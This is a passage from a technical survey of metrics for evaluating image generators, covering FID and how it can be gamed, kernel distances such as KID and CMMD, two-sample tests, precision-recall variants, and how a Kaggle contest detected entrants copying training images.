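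In one experiment, researchers froze the generator that Yang and colleagues had started from and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, optimizing it only to lower FID. The pattern was clearly visible and made every image worse, but the FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

The other experiment followed a different generator, JiT-B, as it trained on Inception-v3 features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception-v3 ratio improved by 29.4%, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they used Inception-v3 features to train JiT-B, which normally needs 50 steps per image, to generate each image in one step. Its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48.

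Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed extractor, because training never penalises flaws that it does not detect. They add an extractor that keeps learning. Training alternates between updating this extractor to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. The extractor thus plays the same kind of role as the discriminator in a GAN.

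The extractor could make the distance 100 times larger, without revealing any new difference, by multiplying all its features by 10. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images always have the same spread. JiT-B's FID was 0.79 with the rescaling and 10.69 without it, compared with 1.00 for Yang and colleagues' method.

To check for hacking, they also averaged the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which they had not used as fixed training targets. On this measure, the larger JiT-L scored 3.20 with their method and 5.46 with Yang and colleagues'. The FIDs were almost the same, 0.73 and 0.77, so FID alone would have missed most of the improvement. Any generator trained on pretrained features, including a GAN with a pretrained discriminator, should likewise be scored with at least one extractor that played no part in its training.

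### Where FID is still reliable

FID still reliably identifies bad generators. When Yang and colleagues ran JiT-L in one step without retraining it, its Inception Score collapsed and its FID rose from 2.59 to 291.59. FID can also track gradual changes within one model. Chen strengthened the truncation of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces in three stages, which made its output less and less varied. With 5,000 images, the FID measured against the untruncated output rose from a baseline of 5.97 to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89.

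Despite their criticism of FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call it highly dependable for monitoring a training run. They add that when a hyperparameter change lowers FID, the images generally look better too. This assessment reflects informed experience rather than a controlled result, since it rests partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They say FID can mislead when comparing models with sufficiently different architectures or training methods, because one model may reproduce the irrelevant ImageNet features better than another.

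FID also needs no human judges and takes a few minutes once the images exist. It allows comparison with almost a decade of published results, which is why Yang and colleagues still report it. These comparisons depend on matching settings. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the same StyleGAN2 model scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch version.

FID comparisons become less reliable as scores get lower. With 50,000 images, a model scoring in the tens or hundreds and one scoring in the low single digits almost always differ visibly in image quality or variety. Below about 10, a lower FID is good evidence of improvement between versions of one model, but weak evidence that one design is better than another. In the selection experiment, FID fell by 3.5 to 9.4 points with no obvious improvement in the images. Once a score approaches that of real held-out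 images, which was 1.68 in the ImageNet tests, a further decrease is almost no evidence of better quality.

These thresholds do not carry over to smaller samples or other datasets, where real held-out images may score much higher. With 512 images, a score of 24.7 was entirely due to sampling noise. For close comparisons, a second Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features takes little extra compute because it reuses the images generated for FID.

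## Kernel distances and two-sample tests

FID reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance and compares those, while kernel distances compare the images pair by pair. Two-sample tests assess whether a difference between the sets could be due to chance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two images' features as a number. If a generator is perfect, a generated image is on average as similar to a real image as two real images are to each other. MMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets:

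$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two different real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are two different generated ones.

Take a single feature and the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose two real images have feature values 0 and 1, and two generated ones have 2 and 3. The two images in each set have a similarity of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. The four pairs across the sets have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate of MMD² is therefore $0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.222 \approx 0.77$.

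The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed, is MMD² computed on Inception-v3 features with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

where $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching features and $d = 2{,}048$ is their number. Multiplying out the cube gives products of up to three feature values. KID therefore compares the means and covariances, as FID does, and also third-order statistics such as lopsidedness.

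### Why KID can be negative

If both sets in the example had the values 0 and 1, the estimate would be $0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.803 \approx -0.39$. This negative value is valid. If real and generated features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, any two separate images have an average similarity of 0.803, whether or not they come from the same set, so the estimate has an expected value of exactly 0. Since some draws give positive estimates, others must give negative ones.

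This works because the formula never compares an image with itself. Including those pairs, which all have a similarity of 1, would raise the average estimate for a perfect generator to about 0.2 with two images per set. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which applies KID to predicted microscope images, treats values near zero, including slightly negative ones, as no detectable difference.

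The lack of bias matters most for small datasets. Chen compared 200 real CIFAR-10 images with 200 others, and with 200 images that a diffusion model made in different numbers of steps:

| Compared with 200 real images | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| 200 other real images | 121.0 | 0.0004 |
| Diffusion model, 25 steps | 130.8 | 0.0148 |
| Diffusion model, 15 steps | 138.3 | 0.0223 |
| Diffusion model, 5 steps | 173.6 | 0.0789 |

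The 25-step model's FID is mostly bias and is only 8% higher than the FID of real images, but its KID is 37 times that of real images.

*Refereeing the Referees* (2024), a study of tests for generators in the physical sciences, points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. To limit the computation, practitioners usually compute KID on many random subsets and average the results. The computation is fast on modern hardware anyway. For 30,000 images with 2,048 features each, MMD took 0.07 seconds on one of Google's AI chips, and the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds.

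### CMMD

That timing comes from *Rethinking FID*, in which Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) changed both the features and the kernel. Their metric, CMMD, applies MMD² to CLIP features with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. They set the bandwidth $\sigma$, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, to 10 and multiplied the result by 1,000 to make the values easier to read.

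They tested the metrics on Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each image over several iterations. One version ran all its iterations and the other stopped early, which made its images worse. Three people judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
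| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both favoured the worse model. KID does not assume the features are Gaussian, so the Inception features are a more likely cause of the error than the Fréchet formula. In another test, Jayasumana and colleagues encoded Muse's images as sequences of codes, replaced a random 20% of the codes and decoded the result. This visibly damaged the images. CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

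These two examples involve the same generator and don't show how often such disagreement happens. The metrics also used COCO photographs as the reference, while the raters judged images made from a different set of prompts.

*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for the Gaussian kernel. With this kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, whereas KID's cubic kernel cannot detect differences in moments above the third. At the published settings, however, this advantage nearly disappears. CLIP features are scaled to length 1, so the squared distance between two images is at most 4, and with $\sigma = 10$ the kernel ranges only from 0.98 to 1. Over this range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so MMD mostly compares means. Expanding the exponential shows that two sets with the same mean CLIP features can have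 a CMMD of at most about 0.1, however much they differ in other ways. Most of the 0.721 and 0.951 in the Muse comparison must therefore come from differences in the mean.

*M3-Score* (2026), a set of metrics for generated radiology images, sets the bandwidth from the typical distance between images and averages over several bandwidths. It also replaces CLIP, which lacks knowledge of medical images.

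### Can a classifier tell the two sets apart?

Another approach is to guess which images in a mixture are real and which are generated, and see how often the guesses are right. If the two distributions are the same, no method can do better than 50% on average.

The nearest-neighbour test requires no training. It pools equal numbers of real and generated images, finds each image's closest neighbour in feature space, and predicts that the image has the same label, real or generated, as that neighbour. An accuracy near 100% means the sets are easy to separate. An accuracy well below 50% is a sign of copying. If the generated set were an exact copy of the real one, each image's nearest neighbour would be its copy in the other set, and the accuracy would be 0%.

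Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, report the accuracy separately for real and generated images. They compared 2,000 held-out photographs with 2,000 images from each of four GANs, using features from ResNet-34, another ImageNet classifier. The four included DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and LSGAN, which replaces the cross-entropy loss with a squared error.

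| Compared with real images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on generated images | Overall | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real images | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0.019 |
| WGAN-GP | 76.5% | 86.0% | 81.2% | 0.194 |
| DCGAN | 75.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 0.205 |
| LSGAN | 80.4% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 0.232 |
| WGAN | 88.0% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 0.270 |

For every GAN, the accuracy is higher on generated images than on real ones. Xu and colleagues interpret this as partial mode collapse, because images crowded around a few centres mostly have each other as neighbours. They also suggest that DCGAN covers the real data better than WGAN-GP, but the 0.6-point gap between the two on real images is smaller than the sampling error of about one point.

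Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier instead:

1. Pool equal numbers of real and generated images and label them.
2. Split the pool at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to separate real from generated images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second part.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two distributions were the same.

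The accuracy of a classifier that is guessing on $n$ test images is roughly normal, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 test images the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence that the two distributions differ.

This amounts to training a new discriminator after GAN training ends. Unlike the GAN's own discriminator, it has not adapted to earlier versions of the generator, and its score comes from held-out images. The images it most confidently labels as fake also show what is wrong with the generator.

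When Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran such tests on raw pixels, the accuracy was nearly perfect for every DCGAN they trained, however good its images looked. The generators left faint checkerboard patterns that were enough to identify their images. Tests on ResNet features gave more useful rankings, which they suggested using to choose between models and decide when to stop training. They admitted that these rankings were hard to evaluate objectively.

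### Xu and colleagues' comparison

Xu and colleagues also tested whether each metric responded correctly to a known change in a set of images. They compared the Inception Score, a modified Mode Score, MMD, the Wasserstein distance, FID and nearest-neighbour accuracy on celebrity faces and bedroom photographs. All the metrics used ResNet-34, and most of the tests used sets of 2,000 images.

| Check | Procedure | Result with ResNet features |
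|---|---|---|
| Telling real from generated | Replace a growing share of real images with DCGAN output | The Inception and Mode Scores moved the wrong way on bedrooms |
| Mode collapse | Group real images into 50 clusters and replace whole clusters with their centres | All the metrics responded |
| Missing modes | Remove clusters and fill the gaps with images from the others | The Inception and Mode Scores barely changed |
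| Harmless changes | Shift images by up to 4 pixels or rotate them by up to 15 degrees | All the metrics stayed nearly constant |
| Sample size | Find how many images separate DCGAN output from real images | The Wasserstein distance needed about 1,000, while MMD, FID and nearest-neighbour accuracy needed far fewer |
| Copying | Replace part of a held-out set with training images, then compare its scores against training and validation images | The Inception and Mode Scores missed it |

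They recommended MMD and the nearest-neighbour test, and also rated FID as a good metric. The choice of features mattered more than the choice among these three. On raw pixels, the Wasserstein distance to the real data was smaller for a partly collapsed set than for a second set of real images, and every metric penalised harmless shifts and rotations.

These checks are good at ruling metrics out, and they are strong evidence against using the Inception Score on faces or bedrooms. They are less useful for choosing among the metrics that passed, because the simulated faults were large and the GANs were so weak that nearest-neighbour accuracy was above 80% for all of them. None of the checks tested whether a metric could rank two good generators.

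### ZID

MMD adds the similarity within the real set to the similarity within the generated set. Chen's Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID) keeps the two separate and compares each with its average over random shuffles of the "real" and "generated" labels.

If the generated images are shifted away from the real ones, the similarity within each group is higher than after shuffling, because shuffling mixes the two groups. If the generated images are too alike, the similarity among them is higher than after shuffling, but the similarity among the real images can be lower. The two changes then largely cancel in MMD's sum, but not in the difference between the two similarities. The sign of that difference shows whether the generated images have too little spread or too much.

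ZID calculates the sum and the difference with three measures of similarity: a wide Gaussian kernel, a narrow one, and a ranking of nearest neighbours. It combines the six results into one score, and a single large result is enough to raise it. To get a p-value, Chen shuffles the labels 499 times and recalculates the score each time. The p-value is the share of the 500 labellings, including the true one, whose score is at least as high as the true labelling's. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.002.

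The sign is the most useful addition. Chen tested a diffusion model at four strengths of guidance, comparing 500 generated images of one ImageNet class with 500 real ones:

| Guidance | FID | KID | ZID's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.0467 | Too much spread |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.0087 | Too little spread, by a small margin |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.0322 | Too little spread |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.0567 | Too little spread |

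FID is almost the same at the weakest and strongest guidance, although the samples have opposite faults. Measuring realism and variety separately, as precision and recall do, also distinguishes the two settings.

ZID also did better than KID in the tests with mild and severe damage to CIFAR-10 features. For mode collapse and the four kinds of damage that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, KID gave the severe version the worse score in 48% to 64% of trials, compared with 83% to 100% for ZID. However, the nearest-neighbour ranking alone did about as well in these trials, so the full six-part score may be more complicated than necessary. ZID also gave no direction for the diffusion model with 15 or 25 steps, because the three similarity measures did not all give the same sign. Chen designed both the metric and the tests, and did not compare ZID with human judgements.

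### Too few images and too many

An unbiased metric can still be too noisy to detect a fault. The power of a test is the share of trials in which it detects a real difference. Chen measured it on artificial data with 100 features by shrinking one set's spread by 5%, a mild loss of variety. With 1,000 samples per set, KID detected the change in 8.3% of trials, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate. FID detected it in 75%. A test that combines the sum and the difference for only one of ZID's similarity measures, the wide Gaussian kernel, detected it in 100%. With 100 samples per set, KID's power stayed below 25% even when the spread shrank by a quarter. A KID near zero on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that a generator has kept its variety.

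KID is much better at detecting a shift in the average features. With 200 real images per set and a shifted copy, its power was 89%, the highest of the 12 existing metrics that Chen compared with ZID. The classifier test was weak at this sample size, detecting the removal of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in 15% of Chen's trials, compared with 88% for KID and 93% for FID.

KID also fails in some of the same ways as FID. The noise images that Chen optimised to fool FID had a KID of −0.00005, slightly better than the 0.00001 for real held-out photographs.

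KID and CMMD scores have no fixed scale, so a KID of 0.01 means little on its own. The scores depend on the kernel and the features, and can differ even between two versions of Inception-v3. Scoring real images against other real images gives a reference point, as it does for FID. Nearest-neighbour and classifier accuracy are easier to interpret because 50% always means that the method cannot distinguish the two sets.

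With enough images, a two-sample test will reject any imperfect generator. Suppose a classifier distinguishes real from generated images with 51% accuracy, barely better than chance. With 1,000 test images, the p-value is about 0.26, which is no evidence of a difference. With 100,000 test images, it is below one in a billion, although the generator is the same.

Current tests can distinguish a typical generator's images from real ones with a few hundred images. Chen compared 450 real ImageNet photographs with BigGAN images at four truncation settings. The ZID score rose from 328 to 1,150 as truncation reduced the variety of the images, but the p-value was 0.002 at every setting. The p-value therefore cannot rank generators that all differ detectably from the real data. The p-value is more useful as a check on sample size, since a test that cannot distinguish a generator's images from real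 ones probably has too few images to rank that generator against another good one.

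## Separate scores for realism, variety and copying

FID, KID and the Inception Score each combine fidelity and diversity in one number, so a poor score does not show which of the two is lacking. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* with two GANs trained on MNIST, both with an FID of 49. One generated clear digits but left out some of the ten, while the other generated all ten badly. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's. They proposed replacing the single score with precision, which measures fidelity, and recall, which measures diversity.

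### Precision and recall as a curve

Their method compares how the real and generated images spread over groups of similar images:

1. Compute Inception features for both sets, pool them, and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means.
2. For each cluster $i$, find the share $p_i$ of the real images and the share $q_i$ of the generated images that fall in it.
3. For many values of a trade-off setting $\lambda$, compute

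$$\text{precision}(\lambda) = \sum_i \min(\lambda p_i,\, q_i), \qquad \text{recall}(\lambda) = \sum_i \min(p_i,\, q_i/\lambda)$$

The result is a curve, because precision and recall can trade off against each other even for a fixed generator. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and a generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. At $\lambda = 1.8$, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56, because 56% of the real images (all the cats and a ninth of the dogs) have the same 9-to-1 mix as the generated images. At $\lambda = 1$, both are 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.2$, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. If the generator made only cats, recall could never exceed 0.5.

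In a test on CIFAR-10, Sajjadi and colleagues compared a reference set of photographs from five classes with sets containing one to ten classes. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs but different precision-recall curves, since the missing class lowered recall and the extra class lowered precision.

Most researchers now report only the two ends of the curve, the highest possible precision and the highest possible recall. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that both can be 1 for very different distributions, as long as the distributions cover the same region. The generator that makes 90% cats is an example. The two numbers show whether a kind of image is missing, but not whether it is too rare.

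### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

The usual two-number version comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They found that clustering fails when a generator packs many images into a small region of feature space, as it does under truncation. Those images can end up in clusters without any real images, which lowers precision even if they all look real.

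Their method estimates the region that each set occupies:

1. Compute features for equal numbers of real images $x_i$ and generated images $y_j$. They used 50,000 of each and VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier.
2. Around each real image, draw a sphere that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, at a distance $r_k(x_i)$. They recommend $k = 3$.
3. Precision is the share of the $M$ generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
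4. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of the $N$ real images that fall inside at least one.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i) \text{ for some } i\big]$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(y_j) \text{ for some } j\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A larger $k$ makes the spheres bigger and raises both scores, so scores are comparable only at the same $k$.

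Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the scores on four versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. The first, heavily truncated, made clear but similar faces. The second made more varied faces, the third had the best FID but made some distorted faces, and nearly all the faces from the fourth were poor. The second and fourth versions had almost the same FID. The clustering method gave the last three nearly perfect scores and the first the lowest precision. Nearest-neighbour precision fell with each version, and recall rose over the first three, which matched the images.

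The scores also explain some surprisingly good FIDs. BigGAN has a good FID on the ImageNet classes for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Real photographs in these classes vary little, so a generator can miss much of their variety and still get a good FID.

### Density and coverage

A single unusual real image can have a huge sphere, since its nearest neighbours are far away, and any generated image inside that sphere counts as realistic. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements to reduce this effect:

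$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_j\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(x_i) \text{ for some } j\big]$$

Density counts how many spheres around real images each generated image falls in and divides by $k$, so one oversized sphere adds only $1/k$ to that image's score. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains a generated image. Unlike recall, it draws no spheres around generated images, many of which may be bad.

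Suppose the feature space is a line, with real images at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and $k = 1$. The distances to the nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 1 and 8, so the spheres are the intervals from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 18.

| Generated images | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5 | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1/4 |
| One at 0.5 | 1 | undefined | 2 | 2/4 |
| Two, at 0.5 and 5 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
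| Two, at 0 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3/4 |

The image at 5 is far from every real one and counts as realistic only because of the outlier at 10. Density does not help because $k$ is 1. With $k = 2$, the image's density drops to 0.5, while its precision stays at 1. Recall has a similar weakness because generated images that lie far apart have large spheres. The two generated images at 0 and 10 therefore get perfect recall.

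Naeem and colleagues chose $k = 5$ with 10,000 images per set so that two identical distributions would have an expected coverage above 0.95. A real image is uncovered only if its five nearest neighbours in the pooled sets are all real. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the probability is about $(1/2)^5$, which gives an expected coverage of 0.97.

Density has no upper limit, and it reaches 2 in the table. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, found density badly biased and unstable with 10,000 samples or fewer, even when the real and generated distributions were identical. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also calls it unreliable as the number of samples grows large. In another of Park and Kim's tests, coverage stayed at 1 while they widened the generated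 distribution from a fifth of the real one's width to its full width. One generated image is enough to cover a sphere, so coverage can miss large differences in how densely the generator fills a region.

### The sanity checks

Each new pair of metrics fixed a known failure of earlier pairs, but few researchers checked whether the fix caused others. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the known failures and tested six pairs on all of them. They first listed six requirements for a metric:

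- **Purpose:** it measures something of practical interest, gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or correlates with a quantity that is impractical to measure.
- **Hyperparameters:** it has few settings, with clear effects.
- **Data:** it needs no more real data than is available. They set the limit at 1,000 samples.
- **Bounds:** it has clear lowest and highest values.
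- **Invariance:** it ignores changes that do not affect quality, such as a change of units.
- **Computation:** it runs in reasonable time.

The checks use artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. In one, the real and generated data follow Gaussians that differ only in their means, and the generated mean moves from one side of the real mean to the other. To meet the purpose criterion, a metric must peak when the two distributions coincide and fall on both sides. To meet the bounds criterion, it must also come within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and of 0 at the ends. Most of the checks use 1,000 samples, and many require a metric to pass in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

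The 14 set-ups yield 30 pass-or-fail results for each metric. The table counts the passes.

| Pair | How it differs | Fidelity passes | Diversity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | The 2019 method | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | Counts real spheres, and draws none around generated samples | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | Uses one sphere that holds a chosen share of the data, in features from a specially trained network | 11 | 9 |
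| Precision cover and recall cover | Requires several samples in a sphere, not just one | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | Takes the lower of two scores, with spheres around the real or the generated data | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | Replaces inside-or-outside with an estimated probability | 13 | 10 |

The checks are not equally important for every use, and only some may apply to a given image dataset, so the totals do not rank the metrics. The failures that all the metrics share are more informative. None of the metrics behaved correctly when two distributions differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others. None reliably distinguished continuous numbers from finely rounded ones, which matters mostly for tables of data. None gave stable values as the size of both datasets grew past 1,000. All six diversity metrics failed the purpose test for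 mode collapse, in which a single broad cluster replaced two real ones.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Even the best possible score can change with the data. In 64 dimensions, for example, the integrated version of α-precision never exceeded about 0.5, a value that meant poor data in fewer dimensions. For comparing generators, they advise:

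- checking how the scores change with the size of the dataset
- preferring nearest-neighbour precision, or probabilistic precision and recall, when missing or invented modes matter
- avoiding nearest-neighbour precision and recall, and symmetric precision, when the data contain outliers
- computing several suitable metrics and seeing whether they agree

One objection is that toy distributions are unlike real data. Räisä and colleagues reply that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complex ones. Their reply is convincing for the absolute values, which were wrong even when the right answer was obvious. It is less convincing for comparisons between image generators, which typically use 50,000 images and features from a pretrained network, because the checks do not show how often a metric would rank two generators in the wrong order in that setting.

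### Clipping the outliers

In response, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, changed density in three ways:

1. They shrink every real sphere whose radius is above the median radius down to the median.
2. They limit each generated image's contribution to 1, so that one image in many spheres cannot make up for a bad one.
3. They divide the result by the score of the real images themselves, leaving each image's own sphere out, and limit the final score to 1.

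In the example on a line, the sphere around 10 shrinks to the interval from 9 to 11. The generated image at 5 then scores 0, and the one at 0.5 scores 1.

Clipped Coverage counts the generated images in each real image's sphere, up to $k$, instead of checking whether there is at least one. A correction then makes the score fall linearly as bad samples replace good ones. A score of 0.4 is meant to match the score of a mixture of 40% real images and 60% bad ones.

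The effect on CIFAR-10 generators is large:

| Generator | Type | Density | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESFLOW | Normalising flow | 2.47 | 0.00 |
| WGAN-GP | GAN | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| LSGM-ODE | Diffusion | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The two weakest generators score as the most realistic on density. Salvy and colleagues traced RESFLOW's score to outliers in the real data. Four unusual photographs, including one of a horse that seems to have two legs, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images in their spheres, while 48,373 real photographs had none.

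The gains on the sanity checks were smaller. When Salvy and colleagues reran the 30 checks, Clipped Density passed 19 and density passed 17. Density had passed 18 in the original run, which used different random seeds. Clipped Coverage passed 14 and coverage passed 13. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two, its scores of 0.947 and 0.941 fell just short of the required 0.95. In the other two, its score fell when the generator invented new modes, which they consider correct because fewer samples were left for the real ones. Clipped Coverage passed the purpose test for mode collapse, which all six earlier diversity metrics had failed. Both new metrics still failed the checks on a single differing dimension, finely rounded numbers and dataset size.

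The absolute scores also need careful interpretation. A GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.06 for Clipped Density and 0.03 for Clipped Coverage, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 6% and 3% good samples. But the bad samples in their image tests were pure noise, so a Clipped Density of 0.06 does not mean that 94% of the X-rays look wrong to a doctor. The scores were also computed from DINOv2 features, which may represent medical images poorly. On ordinary photographs, the scores' correlation with how often people mistook generated images for real ones was above 0.8 on three of four datasets, but there was no significant correlation on the fourth, FFHQ faces.

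### Generators that outscore real photographs

High precision does not mean generated images are as realistic as photographs. Yang and colleagues computed nearest-neighbour precision and recall for 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and for images from many generators, using the training images as the reference.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 0.75 | 0.66 |
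| VAR-d30 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| pMF-H | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| pMF-H after training on Fréchet distances | 0.77 | 0.68 |

A quarter of the real photographs fall outside the region defined as realistic, because they include unusual scenes far from any neighbour. A generator that produces only typical images avoids these cases. VAR-d30, which builds an image from coarse to fine, scores 0.07 higher than the photographs in precision and 0.07 lower in recall, as one would expect from truncation or guidance.

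The generator in the last row scores higher than the photographs on both measures, although people still preferred the photographs to its images. People also preferred images from generators trained on Fréchet distances to images from the original generators, yet pMF-H's precision fell after that training. A small difference in precision between strong generators is therefore weak evidence about realism, and the scores of held-out photographs are a more useful reference point than a score of 1.

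### Why copying earns good scores

A generator that reproduces its training images has an FID close to 0 against the training set, and a precision of 1 because every copy lies at the centre of a real sphere. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that two copies can be enough for perfect nearest-neighbour scores if they are the two training images furthest apart. Their spheres then contain every other training image, as the spheres of the pair at 0 and 10 did on the line. On a large dataset, coverage would detect this problem because two images can lie in only a few real spheres, but it would not detect a generator that copies the whole training set.

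### The Kaggle competition

Copying training images became a practical problem in 2019, when the competition site Kaggle ran a contest to generate pictures of dogs and entrants had strong incentives to copy. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *On Training Sample Memorization*. Entrants trained a model on 20,579 dog photographs from ImageNet, with nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access, and submitted 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The top five won $2,000 each. The contest drew 924 teams and 11,192 submissions.

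The organisers expected copying, so they multiplied each FID by a penalty. For every generated image, they found the most similar training image in feature space and computed 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 for an exact copy. The average of these values is the memorisation distance $s$. The score, called the Memorization-Informed FID (MiFID), was

$$\text{MiFID} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{FID}/(s + \epsilon) & \text{if } s < \tau \\ \mathrm{FID} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

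where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $\tau$ is a threshold. A submission below the threshold with $s = 0.1$ would have its FID multiplied by about 10. The public leaderboard used Inception-v3 features. The final ranking used NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, because it separated copied from original submissions more cleanly, and it added other dog photographs to the reference set.

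Bai and colleagues then read the code of the 1,000 best submissions and found four kinds of deliberate copying:

- Some entrants cropped, blended or added noise to the training photographs.
- Some trained a network to output a particular training photograph for each input code.
- Some passed the training photographs through an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, so that the small losses would help them escape the penalty.
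- Some built a GAN that memorised. They trained its discriminator only on the training photographs until it recognised them, froze it, and then trained the generator against it with one input code per photograph.

These submissions had some of the best FIDs on both leaderboards, so the extra photographs in the final reference set did not expose them. After long debate, the organisers banned the memorising GANs.

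Bai and colleagues also looked for accidental copying in about 500 legitimate submissions. Models with a lower FID tended to have a lower memorisation distance, with a correlation of about 0.96 on each leaderboard. The researchers consider this evidence that unintentional memorisation is common, especially because the correlation remained high among the top 100, whose images were hard to rank by eye. The evidence is weaker than it looks because a better generator's images should be closer to the training photographs anyway, and the analysis did not include unseen photographs for comparison.

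### How copy detectors fail

MiFID penalised some honest submissions and missed some copied ones, because their distances overlapped slightly. The organisers therefore let penalised entrants appeal, and they read the code of high-ranked teams that had escaped the penalty. The automatic score cut reviewing time to about a fifth but could not replace human review. Because MiFID averages over all the images, it can also miss partial copying. If a tenth of the images are exact copies and the rest have a distance of 0.3, the average is 0.27, which would pass a threshold of 0.2.

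Authenticity, the measure Alaa and colleagues used to re-score the intensive-care competition, is the share of generated samples that are not counted as copies. Each generated sample is matched to its nearest training sample, and it counts as a copy if it is closer to that training sample than any other training sample is.

With training samples at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, a generated sample at 1.4 counts as a copy because it is 0.4 from the sample at 1, whose nearest training neighbour is 1 away. A generated sample at 7 also counts as a copy because it is 3 from the outlier at 10, whose nearest training neighbour is 8 away. The rule is too strict around outliers, and it can be too lenient in crowded regions, where a slightly altered copy may be further from its original than another training sample is.

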